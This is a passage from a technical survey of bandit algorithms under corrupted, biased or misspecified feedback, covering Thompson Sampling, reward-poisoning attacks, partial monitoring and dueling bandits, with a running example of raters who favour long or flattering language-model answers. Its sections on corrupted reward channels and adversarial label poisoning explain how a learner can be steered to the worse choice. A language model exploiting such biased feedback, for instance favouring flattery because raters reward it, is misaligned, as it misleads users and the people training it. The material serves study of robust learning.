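They also beat a simpler correction, which converts each label separately and passes the results to a standard algorithm. A label of 1 from the best arm becomes a reward of 3, and a label of 0 becomes −2. The average is right, but individual rewards vary far more than the algorithm is designed for. If the channel were curved, the average would also be wrong.

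Unequal errors can also help by accident. If A's labels are perfect and 10% of B's are wrong, the labels average 0.90 and 0.74. Ordinary Thompson Sampling then has a constant of about 0.97, lower than with no errors. This does not contradict the lower bound, which covers only methods that do well on every problem with these channels, and ordinary Thompson Sampling does not. If the true rates were 0.80 for A and 0.85 for B, the labels would average 0.80 and 0.78, and the same agent would settle on A, the worse arm.

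### Raters who favour length or flattery

Human raters produce this second kind of error if they judge some styles of answer more leniently than others. Suppose a language model's plain answers (A) are good 90% of the time, and its long or flattering answers (B) are good 80% of the time. If raters label 60% of the bad B answers as good and all other answers correctly, B's labels average 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, which is higher than A's average of 0.90.

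12% of B's labels are wrong, and none of A's are. If both arms had an error rate close to 12%, regret would slightly more than double. With errors only on B, it rises towards 10,000. Hiring more raters with the same taste does not help, because their average also converges to 0.92.

Someone who knows the bias can repair the damage. With g_B(x) = 0.6 + 0.4x, the divergence kl(0.92, 0.96) is about 0.016, and TS-CF has a leading term of about 71. Even a rough correction works in this example, because any assumed leniency above 20% puts B's estimated rate below A's. But too large a correction would penalise flattering or long answers even when they are better, and an agent that sees only the labels cannot tell which correction is right.

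### Why labels alone cannot reveal the channel

Two worlds can produce exactly the same labels:

- In the first world, A's true rate is 0.9 with 40% of its labels wrong, and B's is 0.8 with 10% wrong.
- In the second world, every label is correct, and the true rates are 0.58 for A and 0.74 for B.

In both worlds, A's labels average 0.58 and B's average 0.74, so any method behaves the same way in each. Each play of B loses 0.1 in the first world, and each play of A loses 0.16 in the second. The best compromise is to play B in about 62% of rounds, which still loses about 6,150 over 100,000 rounds in either world.

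A Bayesian agent could put a prior on the channels as well as the success rates, but the data would never change the odds between two worlds that produce labels with the same probabilities. An agent that started at even odds would still choose A or B with equal probability in round 100,000.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a more general result for an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward and a possibly corrupted observed one. Every combination of true rewards and corruption has a mirror image in which good states are bad but the agent observes the same rewards. If the agent can't rule out either version, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Stronger assumptions may not prevent high regret. Even when at most two states are corrupt, a Bayesian agent that tries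 to maximise true reward can suffer close to the largest possible average loss.

Knowing how often labels are corrupted does not solve the problem either. In *CRIMED*, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) study observations that each have a fixed probability, below one half, of being replaced by a draw from an arbitrary distribution. They show that without a known limit on that probability, nobody can construct a valid confidence interval for an arm's mean. Even with a known limit, no estimator converges to the mean in general, and arms whose means are too close cannot be told apart. In the running example, replacing 10% of labels is enough to reverse the arms' order. If every replacement for A is a 0 and every replacement for B is a 1, A's labels average 0.81 and B's 0.82.

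### What trusted labels add

A trusted label gives the true reward of the arm just played, for instance because an expert has checked the answer. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies how many trusted labels an agent needs when all the others may be false. Its simplest method verifies every result until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T, then plays that arm for the rest of the run and ignores the labels.

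This restores logarithmic regret whatever happens to the other labels. The expected number of verifications is of order ln T/Δ² for each bad arm, or roughly 1,150 in the running example, ignoring constants. Order ln T verifications are also necessary, because with substantially fewer, some pattern of corruption makes regret grow faster than ln T.

A fixed set of trusted labels leaves a fixed chance of picking the wrong arm, so expected regret eventually grows linearly, though the slope can be tiny. With 100 trusted labels for each arm, B's sample average is higher than A's with probability about 2.3%, which adds about 230 to expected regret over 100,000 rounds. With 400 labels for each arm, this addition falls below 1, although the 400 plays of B add another 40. Rangi and colleagues' worst-case bound is much higher because it allows the gap between arms to be very small. With K arms and N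 verifications in total, regret in the worst case is at least a constant times T√(K/N).

These figures require trusted labels for every arm, which is unrealistic if each possible response of a language model is an arm. Developers can then use a small trusted set only if they assume that the bias follows a pattern. For instance, they might use the set to estimate how lenient raters are towards answers of a given length and then correct the remaining labels, but this works only as well as the assumed pattern matches the actual bias.

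Everitt and colleagues describe another setting, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. The agent can recover the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt, so that a majority vote gives the right answer. In both cases, the average loss per round tends to zero.

### Easy, hard and hopeless feedback

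Partial monitoring is a general theory of learning when the agent sees something other than its reward. The agent knows how each combination of its action and a hidden outcome determines both its loss and its feedback, but it observes only the feedback. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted games with two outcomes into four classes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite games. The classes differ in the best achievable worst-case regret:

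| Class | Worst-case regret | What the feedback allows |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever the outcome, so there is nothing to learn |
| Easy | order √T | The agent can compare two competing actions from their own feedback |
| Hard | order T^(2/3) | The comparison requires feedback from some other, more costly action |
| Hopeless | order T | No combination of feedback settles the comparison |

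An ordinary bandit is an easy game, since its regret is of order √T when the gap between the arms can be arbitrarily small.

*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that show where the boundary lies. In one, a service either returns a weak language model's answer or pays for a strong model's answer. Paying reveals whether the weak answer was right, so one of the two competing actions supplies all the information the agent needs, and the game is easy.

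In the other, a spam filter sends each email to the inbox or the spam folder and gets no feedback unless it pays an expert. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and the expert costs more than 1/2, asking is never the best action for the current email, and the game is hard. Asking n times costs about n and leaves an error of order 1/√n in the estimates, which can add losses of about T/√n over T rounds. The two amounts balance when n is about T^(2/3), or 2,150 for 100,000 rounds.

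Shared random errors leave a bandit in the easy class. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) includes a similar case, in which the agent observes a weighted average of its own arm's loss and the mean loss of all arms. However small the weight on its own arm, the difference between two arms' observations remains proportional to the difference between their losses, so the bandit stays in the easy class, with a larger constant in the regret bound.

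If the channel is unknown and unrestricted, the game is hopeless, because the agent can't infer anything definite about the true rewards from the labels. If the agent can also request trusted labels, at some loss per request, the game becomes hard, with worst-case regret of order T^(2/3). Rangi and colleagues derive the same rate: when each verification counts as one unit of loss, the sum of regret and verification loss is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case.

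Balagopalan and colleagues' algorithms achieve the best growth rates for easy and hard games, and they work with general prediction models and information about each round, such as the text of a prompt. This result assumes that one of the models under consideration describes the true outcomes, which is a strong assumption when the outcomes are human judgements.

### Corruption with a limited budget

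Another line of work limits the total size of the errors but assumes nothing about their pattern. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, let an adversary alter the rewards, as in fake reviews or click fraud. The largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds, may not exceed a budget C. They also show that a method with logarithmic regret on clean data must, on some problems, lose an amount that grows in proportion to C.

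*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) nearly matches this with an algorithm called BARBAR. Its regret is of order KC plus a term of order (ln T)²/Δ for each bad arm, and it does not need C as an input. BARBAR works in epochs of increasing length. It still plays every arm occasionally, and it chooses arms using only data from the previous epoch, so the effect of early corruption fades.

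The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With BARBAR's stated constants and a 1% failure probability, the first two epochs last more than 100,000 rounds in the running example. During those epochs, BARBAR plays A and B equally often and incurs a regret of about 5,000.

The result also requires the adversary to act before seeing the agent's choice. An adversary who sees the choice first needs to change far fewer labels. Suppose this adversary turns A's first eight results into failures, which takes about seven changes. By the same calculation as for an unlucky start, ordinary Thompson Sampling would then play A only about once in two million rounds, losing nearly 10,000 units of reward. Rangi and colleagues prove that, for every method with logarithmic regret, such an adversary can make regret linear with an expected corruption of order ln T.

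Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) protect Thompson Sampling by adding a bonus to each arm's posterior mean (*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*). For an arm with k plays the bonus is C/(k + 1), enough to offset the largest drop the adversary could have caused in that mean. An arm that the adversary has made look worse than it is therefore keeps getting played, and the bonus shrinks as its data accumulate. For N arms, regret is at most of order √(NT ln N) + NC. This is the third grade of guarantee, since the bound is no longer logarithmic even if C is zero. If the budget C is unknown, the agent can plan for a budget of √(T ln N/N), about 186 in the running example.

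Recent results have narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds, mostly for linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of d numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) lets the adversary see the agent's choice and achieves regret of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, when C is known. The dC term matches the lower bound.

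Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, prove a bound that looks much better, but it is for regret measured on the corrupted losses. With finitely many arms, this regret grows like ln T plus a multiple of √C. Corruption can change the agent's total loss and the best arm's total loss by up to C each, so regret on the true losses can be higher by as much as 2C. The guarantee suits an environment that really has changed for a while, but it is much weaker when raters have misjudged the answers.

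The damage from one false label also depends on the setting. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound of order C/(p(1 − p)) for 0-or-1 rewards with a small success rate p. Because successes are so rare, hiding one conceals the evidence from many rounds. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) considers N agents that share all their observations. In that setting, one unit of corruption can do N units of damage.

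Budget bounds are useful when false labels are rare, as with an occasional fake review, but they guarantee little under a lasting bias. The raters who overlook 60% of the bad flattering answers change 12% of B's labels, a budget of about 12,000 over 100,000 rounds. Any bound that allows that much regret exceeds the 10,000 an agent would lose by playing B every time.

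## Proofs for a wrong model of the feedback: correlated errors, misspecification and approximate posteriors

A reward model's mistakes are correlated, unlike those of the lenient raters in the last section, who were biased but made each mistake independently. If it underrates an answer because of an unusual phrase, it will underrate that answer every time, and probably other answers with that phrase too. An agent that treats these scores as independent evidence has a wrong model of its feedback, and its regret can grow like a power of T or even in proportion to T.

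### Why repeated scores do not average out

Suppose any two labels for the same arm have correlation ρ, and a single label has variance v. The average of n labels then has variance

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0, a hundred labels cut the standard error to a tenth. With ρ = 0.05, the variance never falls below 5% of v, so no number of labels gives more information than 20 independent ones. The Beta update assumes the labels are independent, so after 1,000 correlated labels the posterior is as narrow as after 1,000 independent ones.

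If the labels' shared error never fades, it acts as a fixed bias and can permanently reverse the estimated ranking of the arms. If it fades over successive plays, the agent's estimates still converge to the true rates, but its early results are less reliable than it assumes, and optimal bandit methods are very sensitive to early results.

### How the best arm gets neglected

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study how often a method with low expected regret has a run with very high regret. Such a method tests arms that look bad only as often as it must to keep expected regret low. If the best arm looks bad early on, the agent may neglect it for most of the run.

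In the earlier example of an unlucky start, A fails in its first n plays with probability 0.1ⁿ, and the agent then neglects it for roughly x = 5ⁿ rounds. Eliminating n gives

P(more than x plays of B) ≈ x^(−ln 10 / ln 5) = x^(−1.43).

The power −1.43 is called the tail exponent. At 100,000 rounds it corresponds to about one run in 14 million, ignoring constant factors.

The general proof uses the change of measure behind the Lai-Robbins bound. In a world where A succeeds at some rate z below 0.8, an optimal method plays A only about ln T / kl(z, 0.8) times. In the real world, A can do equally badly over that many plays by bad luck, with probability about T^(−kl(z, 0.9)/kl(z, 0.8)). The ratio in the exponent is 2.29 for z = 0.5 and 1.64 for z = 0.2, and it falls to 1.43 as z approaches 0, so the most likely way to get a disastrous run is for A to fail every time.

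Overrating B is a much less likely cause. B would need unusually good results over a number of plays proportional to T, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with T.

This lower bound on the tail holds for every method that attains the Lai-Robbins constant, including Thompson Sampling. Fan and Glynn prove the matching upper bound only for KL-UCB. For Thompson Sampling, logarithmic expected regret guarantees that the tail exponent is at most −1.

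### Why −1 is the critical value

The expected number of plays of B is the sum of P(more than x plays) over all x up to T. If that probability falls like 1/x, the sum grows like ln T. If it falls more slowly, like x^(−κ) with κ below 1, the sum grows like T^(1−κ), so regret is no longer logarithmic.

With Gaussian rewards, the exponent is exactly −1 for Thompson Sampling and every other optimal method. Gaussian rewards have no lower bound, so a few very low early rewards can make the best arm look so bad that the algorithm rarely tries it again. Rewards of 0 or 1 can't fall below 0, which leaves a margin of safety. That margin shrinks as the arms' success rates get closer, and for rates of 0.9 and 0.89 the exponent is −1.04.

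Ordinary testing would rarely reveal the problem. Fan and Glynn (2022) prove in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* that most runs of Gaussian Thompson Sampling stay close to the expected regret. For unit-variance rewards and a gap of 0.1, their formula gives an expected regret of about 230 after 100,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 96. A run with regret of nearly 10,000 has a probability of very roughly 1 in 100,000, so a thousand simulated runs would probably not include one.

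Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, find the exact exponent of the regret tail when rewards come from any known finite set of values, such as one to five stars. For rewards anywhere in a bounded interval, they prove that the tail is no heavier than one with exponent −1, though this bound may be pessimistic. Both results concern an algorithm related to KL-UCB and assume independent rewards. Panda and Agrawal leave the fragility of Thompson Sampling to future work.

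### Underestimating the noise

Fan and Glynn's result on a wrong reward variance does cover Thompson Sampling with Gaussian priors, as well as KL-UCB. If the agent assumes Gaussian rewards with variance σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the tail exponent is −σ²/σ₀². When the true variance is higher than the agent assumes, the expected number of wrong plays grows at least roughly like T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²). An agent that assumes half the true variance therefore makes at least roughly √T wrong plays in expectation.

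The same formula applies when the agent records every Gaussian score k times, because this gives the same posterior as assuming a variance k times too small. The exponent is then −1/k. With two copies of every score, wrong plays grow at least roughly like T^0.5, and with ten copies like T^0.9, which is close to linear.

An agent that learns from 0-or-1 labels can't get the variance wrong in this way, because the success rate determines the variance, but it can still be wrong about whether the labels are independent.

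### Correlated successes and failures

Fan and Glynn calculate the effect of correlation for KL-UCB with 0-or-1 rewards. In their example, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time. Its next play succeeds with probability q after a failure and probability w after a success, where w is chosen to keep the long-run rate at 80%. Arms change state only when the agent plays them. The table shows the results when the second-best arm is worse by 0.10 or 0.04.

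| q | w | Correlation between successive results | Tail exponent, gap 0.10 | Tail exponent, gap 0.04 | Expected wrong plays, gap 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.13 | order ln T |
| 0.7 | 0.825 | 0.125 | −1.00 | −0.84 | borderline |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.76 | −0.64 | at least roughly T^0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 | −0.58 | −0.49 | at least roughly T^0.42 |

Runs of failures explain these numbers. With q = 0.6, a failure is followed by another with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, so a run of n failures has a probability of about 0.4ⁿ. With the second-best arm at 0.7, the agent then neglects the best arm for about (1/0.3)ⁿ rounds. The probability of neglecting it for T rounds therefore scales roughly as T^(−0.76), where the exponent is −ln 0.4 / ln 0.3.

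A power of T eventually exceeds any multiple of ln T, but this can take many rounds. At 100,000 rounds, T^0.24 is only about 16, while ordinary exploration accounts for about 400 wrong plays. If the unknown constant in front of T^0.24 is close to 1, the power term overtakes the logarithmic term only after a few trillion rounds. With q = 0.5, it does so after a few million.

By the same arithmetic, the running example reaches the critical −1 when A's chance of failing again after a failure is 20% instead of 10%. The calculation should also hold for Thompson Sampling, because its draws produce the same waiting times, but the theorem covers only KL-UCB. Fan and Glynn's lower bound requires a convergence property that they conjecture optimal methods have in general.

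Gaussian rewards have no margin. If successive rewards have correlation β, and the agent uses the correct variance but assumes the rewards are independent, the exponent for KL-UCB is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β). For a correlation of 0.15, this bound is −0.74, and simulations suggest that the bound is tight.

These results assume that the gap between the arms stays fixed as T grows. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, instead let the gap shrink like 1/√T, for example to about 0.003 for 100,000 rounds. Then the regret of Thompson Sampling changes only gradually as its model gets worse. The arms are so close that the agent cannot reliably separate them even with a correct model, and each mistake adds little regret.

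### Widening the uncertainty

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to treat each observation as weaker evidence than the model implies. Their version of KL-UCB divides the KL divergence by 1 + b, for some b above 0. This multiplies both the tail exponent and the expected number of plays of every bad arm by 1 + b. In the running example, b = 1 moves the exponent from −1.43 to −2.86 and raises the leading term of regret from 26 to 52.

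Fan and Glynn prove that this extra exploration is unavoidable. Any method with a tail exponent of −(1 + b) or better on every problem in a class needs at least 1 + b times the exploration in the Lai-Robbins bound. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) works out the wider trade-off between expected regret and tail risk, and finds that knowing T in advance can help reduce that risk.

In return, regret stays logarithmic under limited misspecification. For Gaussian rewards, the true variance may be up to 1 + b times the assumed one. For the correlated arm with q = 0.6 and a gap of 0.10, a factor 1 + b of about 1.3 brings the exponent back to −1, and a larger factor leaves a margin. In simulations with correlated Gaussian rewards over 10,000 rounds, Fan and Glynn aimed for an exponent of about −1.1 and reached it for correlations up to 0.45, which needed a factor of 2.9.

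For Thompson Sampling with Gaussian rewards, widening means assuming a higher variance, so the earlier formula applies. If the original variance was correct, the tail exponent is −(1 + b).

Widening the draws also makes the data more useful for later analysis. When two arms are equally good, ordinary Thompson Sampling may divide its plays between them unpredictably, which can invalidate standard confidence intervals. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) multiplies the variance of the draws by a factor s that grows with T, however slowly. The best arms then get equal shares of the plays, each bad arm gets about 2s ln(T/s)/Δ² plays, and the standard intervals become valid as T grows. The proof assumes independent noise, so it does not cover correlated labels.

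Widening the posterior adds more regret when the arms share many unknown parameters. Mallick (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, widens it by raising the likelihood to a power α below 1, so that each observation counts as a fraction α of one. With d parameters and α proportional to 1/d, regret is at most of order d^(3/2) √T ln T. A lower bound of order d^(3/2) √T for the same choice of α shows that the widening itself causes the factor d^(3/2).

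No amount of widening the posterior corrects a permanent bias. In the last section's example, A was better, but its labels averaged 0.58 against B's 0.74. With b = 1, the agent would play A about 380 times in 100,000 rounds instead of 190, but would still settle on B.

### Beliefs that fit the agent's own data

So far, the agent has learned a separate average for each arm, and these averages converge to the arms' true mean labels. If the agent instead chooses among a limited set of reward models, the set may not include a correct one.

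Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain what the agent comes to believe. Let K₁ and K₂ be the average KL divergences of the true feedback from models 1 and 2. After t observations, the posterior odds of model 1 against model 2 are roughly exp(t(K₂ − K₁)), so the agent becomes certain of whichever model is closer to the data. The agent sees data only from the arms it plays, so each average weights the arms by how often it plays them, and the closer model can change with its behaviour.

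A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and a belief that meet two conditions:

1. The behaviour is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief puts all its weight on the models closest to the data that this behaviour produces.

If the behaviour of agents who act optimally on their beliefs converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The definition does not require the behaviour to be optimal in reality.

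Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The monopolist believes that demand is a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are both outside these ranges.

If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting line would have a = 40 and b = 3. It would predict sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist would want to switch. If the monopolist always charged 10, every line that fitted the data would make the low price look better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the other. Charging 10 loses 48 each time, or 1.33 per period on average, about 2% of the best revenue. More data never removes this loss, so regret grows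 linearly.

### Thompson Sampling with two wrong models

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what Thompson Sampling does when it has two models and both are wrong. If the same arm is best under both models, the agent plays it forever, even if another arm is actually better. If the models differ on which arm is best, the outcome depends on which model each arm's results favour. The proofs focus on Gaussian rewards, but the classification depends mainly on which model the evidence favours on average, so an example with success rates can illustrate it. The true success rates are again 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B.

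| Regime | Model 1 | Model 2 | Long-run behaviour | True regret over 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | A 0.85, B 0.60 | A 0.60, B 0.80 | Settles on A or on B, depending on early luck | small, or close to 10,000 |
| Uniform dominance | A 0.84, B 0.85 | A 0.60, B 0.50 | Settles on model 1 and plays B | close to 10,000 |
| Self-defeating | A 0.70, B 0.65 | A 0.90, B 0.95 | Keeps switching and plays A about 42% of the time | about 5,800 |

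In the self-confirming case, results from A favour model 1, under which A is the better action, and results from B favour model 2, under which B is better. As one model gains posterior weight, the agent plays that model's preferred action more often and collects more evidence for it. Settling on A and settling on B are both Berk-Nash equilibria, and which one the agent reaches depends on chance.

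In the second case, model 1 fits the results of both arms better, so the agent always ends up believing it, even though it ranks the arms wrongly. A reward model can therefore predict labels more accurately than its rival and still lead the agent to choose the worse arm. If the better-fitting model ranked the arms correctly, the average loss per round would tend to zero.

In the self-defeating case, the best arm under each model produces results that favor the other model. Playing A adds about 0.116 per round to the log-odds of model 2, and playing B adds about 0.086 to those of model 1. In the long run, these effects balance, with the agent playing A 42% of the time. The posterior never converges, so this outcome is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the agent keeps exploring however much data it has.

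Dai and colleagues find conditions for either outcome when there are more than two models. Under mild symmetry assumptions, constant switching among all the models becomes less likely as their number grows, and the agent tends to end up with one model or a small subset.

A wrong prior can do similar damage even if the likelihood is right. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe arms that succeed half the time and risky arms that may succeed 75% of the time. The agent's prior makes good risky arms so improbable that its chance of ever trying one in T rounds is of order 1/T. If a good risky arm exists, the agent loses about 0.25 in expected reward in nearly every round. The uniform prior in the running example prevents this because it gives every success rate a reasonable chance.

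### Approximate posteriors

Even with a correct model, an agent may be unable to compute its posterior exactly, and for large models developers have to approximate it. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows that keeping the approximation error below a small constant in every round does not guarantee sublinear regret. How the guarantee fails depends on how one measures the error.

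Suppose the exact posterior puts almost all its probability on A being best, but an agent using the approximation still plays B 5% of the time. The KL divergence of the exact choice probabilities from the approximate ones is only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If this error never shrinks, the agent can lose 500 over 100,000 rounds by exploring too much.

With the arguments reversed, the divergence grows without limit as the exact probability of B approaches zero, so a bound on it rules out this failure. The bound still allows too little exploration. If the exact posterior gives B a 95% chance of being best, an approximation that always plays B has a divergence of about 0.05. Phan and colleagues construct priors under which results from B carry no information about which arm is better. The 95% probability then never changes, so the agent never plays A, and regret is close to 10,000 if A is the better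 arm.

They also simulated two Gaussian arms with means of 0.6 and 0.5, under a prior that favoured the worse arm. One approximation made the posterior's standard deviation 4.5 times too large, and the other shrank it to 0.3 times the correct value. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 1,000 runs, both had higher regret than exact Thompson Sampling. The agent mostly played the worse arm under the narrow approximation and explored too much under the wide one. Widening a correct posterior can therefore increase regret.

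Forced exploration fixes the second kind of failure. In round t, the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability p_t and otherwise uses the approximate posterior. If p_t tends to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite, the exact posterior eventually concentrates on the best arm. Any constant bound on the reversed divergence then ensures that the approximation does too, and the average loss per round tends to zero. An ensemble of around ln T models, a common substitute for a posterior, satisfies the bound with high probability.

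This is the third grade of guarantee, and the theorem gives no rate. With p_t = 1/t, the agent makes only about 12 forced choices in 100,000 rounds, and with p_t = 1/√t it makes about 630. Half of those 630 are plays of B, which add about 32 units of regret. Phan and colleagues show that the same repair does not work when only the first divergence is bounded, because an agent using the approximation can keep playing B after the exact posterior has ruled it out.

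A little forced exploration isn't enough to correct an agent with the wrong models either. Suppose the agent in the self-confirming example has settled on B. With p_t = 1/√t, it would make about 316 forced plays of A, which would add about 68 to the log-odds of model 1. Its plays of B would add about 9,100 to the log-odds of model 2. The agent would have to play A about 30% of the time to reverse its belief.

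## Proofs for comparisons and learned preference models

In the proofs so far, the agent receives a label for the arm it plays. With comparisons, it learns only which of two responses a person preferred. With a few fixed arms, regret still grows like ln T, but with a larger constant. With many prompts and a learned reward model, the proven bounds for Thompson Sampling are of order √T. Many developers also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, which changes what regret measures.

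### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the agent plays two arms at once and sees only which one wins. Arm i beats arm j with a fixed but unknown probability μ_ij. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) assumes that one arm, the Condorcet winner, beats every other arm more than half the time. The shortfall Δ_i of arm i is the Condorcet winner's chance of beating it minus 1/2, and the regret of a round is the average shortfall of the two arms played. If A is the Condorcet winner and beats B 60% of the time, playing A against B adds 0.05 to regret, and playing B against itself adds 0.1.

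Matching the best arm, A, against itself adds no regret, but it also gives no information, because the outcome is a coin toss whatever the other probabilities are. A dueling agent therefore learns only in rounds that add to its regret, whereas an ordinary bandit agent keeps learning about the best arm while playing it.

To rule out arm i, the agent has to establish that some other arm j beats it. This takes about ln T / kl(μ_ij, 1/2) matches between the two, and the agent can choose the opponent j for which those matches add the least regret. Komiyama and colleagues prove that for every strongly consistent method

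lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ min (Δ_i + Δ_j) / (2 kl(μ_ij, 1/2)) as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over all arms i except the winner, and the minimum over the arms j that beat i.

The proof adapts Lai and Robbins's change of measure. It compares the real world with an alternative one in which arm i narrowly beats every arm that beats it in the real world, making i the overall winner. A strongly consistent agent would match i against itself in nearly every round of the alternative world, but rarely in the real one. To tell the two worlds apart, the agent needs log-odds of about ln T, and the only evidence comes from matches between i and the arms that beat it in the real world.

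Suppose again that B wins 40% of its matches against A. Then

kl(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.6 ln 1.2 ≈ 0.020,

so the agent needs about 50 matches per unit of ln T, which add about 2.5 to regret. Over 100,000 rounds, that is about 570 matches and a regret of 29.

The running example is harder. If the responses have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response, B, wins 47.5% of comparisons. The agent then needs about 800 comparisons per unit of ln T, or about 9,200 over 100,000 rounds. Each comparison loses an average of 0.05 in true reward, so the leading term of the regret is about 460, compared with 26 when the agent sees 0-or-1 rewards directly. Regret still grows logarithmically but with a worse constant, which is the second grade of guarantee. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) considers an agent that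 can use both kinds of feedback. Its lower bound suggests exploring each bad arm using only direct rewards or only comparisons, whichever adds less regret.

An agent can sometimes rule out a losing arm with less regret by matching it against another losing arm than against the winner. In one example from Komiyama and colleagues, arm 1 beats each of three other arms 60% of the time. The other three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. Ruling out one of these three by matching it against arm 1 adds about 2.5 to regret per unit of ln T. A match against the losing arm that beats it 90% of the time adds twice as much regret as a match against arm 1, but the agent needs only about 2.7 such matches per unit of ln T, so the total is about 0.27.

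RMED, an algorithm by the same authors, tracks the evidence that each arm is not the winner and keeps testing every arm whose evidence is within about ln t of the lowest. One version attains the lower bound, including the constant, but needs to know T in advance. A simpler version uses the likely winner as the opponent and attains the bound whenever that opponent is the best choice, as it was for every arm in a test based on six ranking functions from a search engine for scientific papers.

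Some sets of preferences have no Condorcet winner, because a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Theorists then often use the Copeland winner, an arm that beats the most others. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proves a lower bound of order ln T for this case too.

### Double Thompson Sampling

A Thompson Sampling agent for this problem should eventually match the winner against itself, but it must not get stuck matching a worse arm against itself. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, use two independent sets of draws in each round:

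1. For each pair of arms, hold a Beta posterior for the chance that one beats the other, starting from a uniform prior.
2. Count how many others each arm could beat according to its upper confidence bounds, and keep only the arms with the highest count.
3. Draw a value for every pair. The first arm is the one, among those kept, that beats the most others in these draws. Break ties at random.
4. Draw again for each other arm's chance of beating the first arm, and set the first arm's chance against itself to 1/2. Leave out any arm whose lower confidence bound against the first arm is above 1/2. The second arm is the one with the highest value.
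5. Play the match and add the result to that pair's counts.

Suppose A has won six of ten matches against B. The posterior for A's chance of winning is Beta(7, 5), which gives a probability of 0.73 that A is the better arm. The agent chooses each of the two arms for the next match using a separate draw from this posterior. It therefore matches A against itself with probability 52.6%, A against B with 39.8%, and B against itself with 7.5%. As evidence for A accumulates, the agent becomes almost certain to match A against itself.

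With more arms, the confidence bounds also eventually stop the agent from repeatedly choosing the wrong arm first. Suppose the winner beats every other arm only 50.1% of the time, while arm 2 beats all the rest every time. The draws will usually give arm 2 more victories than the winner, so the agent could keep choosing arm 2 first for a long time. The upper confidence bounds exclude arm 2 after enough matches against the winner.

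If B wins 40% of its matches against A, Wu and Liu's bound allows about 250 matches between them per unit of ln T, five times the minimum of 50. The proof gives that minimum for rounds when the agent picks A first. The other 200 come from rounds when it picks B first, where the proof uses a cruder argument based on confidence bounds. Wu and Liu think the result is probably loose, because the upper confidence bounds rarely excluded an arm in their experiments.

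For K arms, the regret bound is of order K² ln T. With a Condorcet winner it improves to order K ln T + K² ln ln T, because the agent picks a bad first arm in only about ln T rounds. Choosing an opponent in those rounds is itself a bandit problem, where the number of poor choices grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, or ln ln T. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) adds that regret rises with the number of winners, since breaking ties at random makes the agent explore all of them.

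Wu and Liu also simulated five ranking functions from a Microsoft search dataset, averaging over 500 runs. When there was a Condorcet winner, the regret of Double Thompson Sampling grew at about the same rate as RMED's in the long run and was lower overall. This suggests that the true constant in its regret is close to optimal, but they proved only the order of growth.

### Why the bounds become √T

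A language model's developers can't keep a separate posterior for every pair of possible responses, so they need a reward model that generalises from one prompt to another. The theory then bounds the reward model's prediction errors instead of counting plays of each arm.

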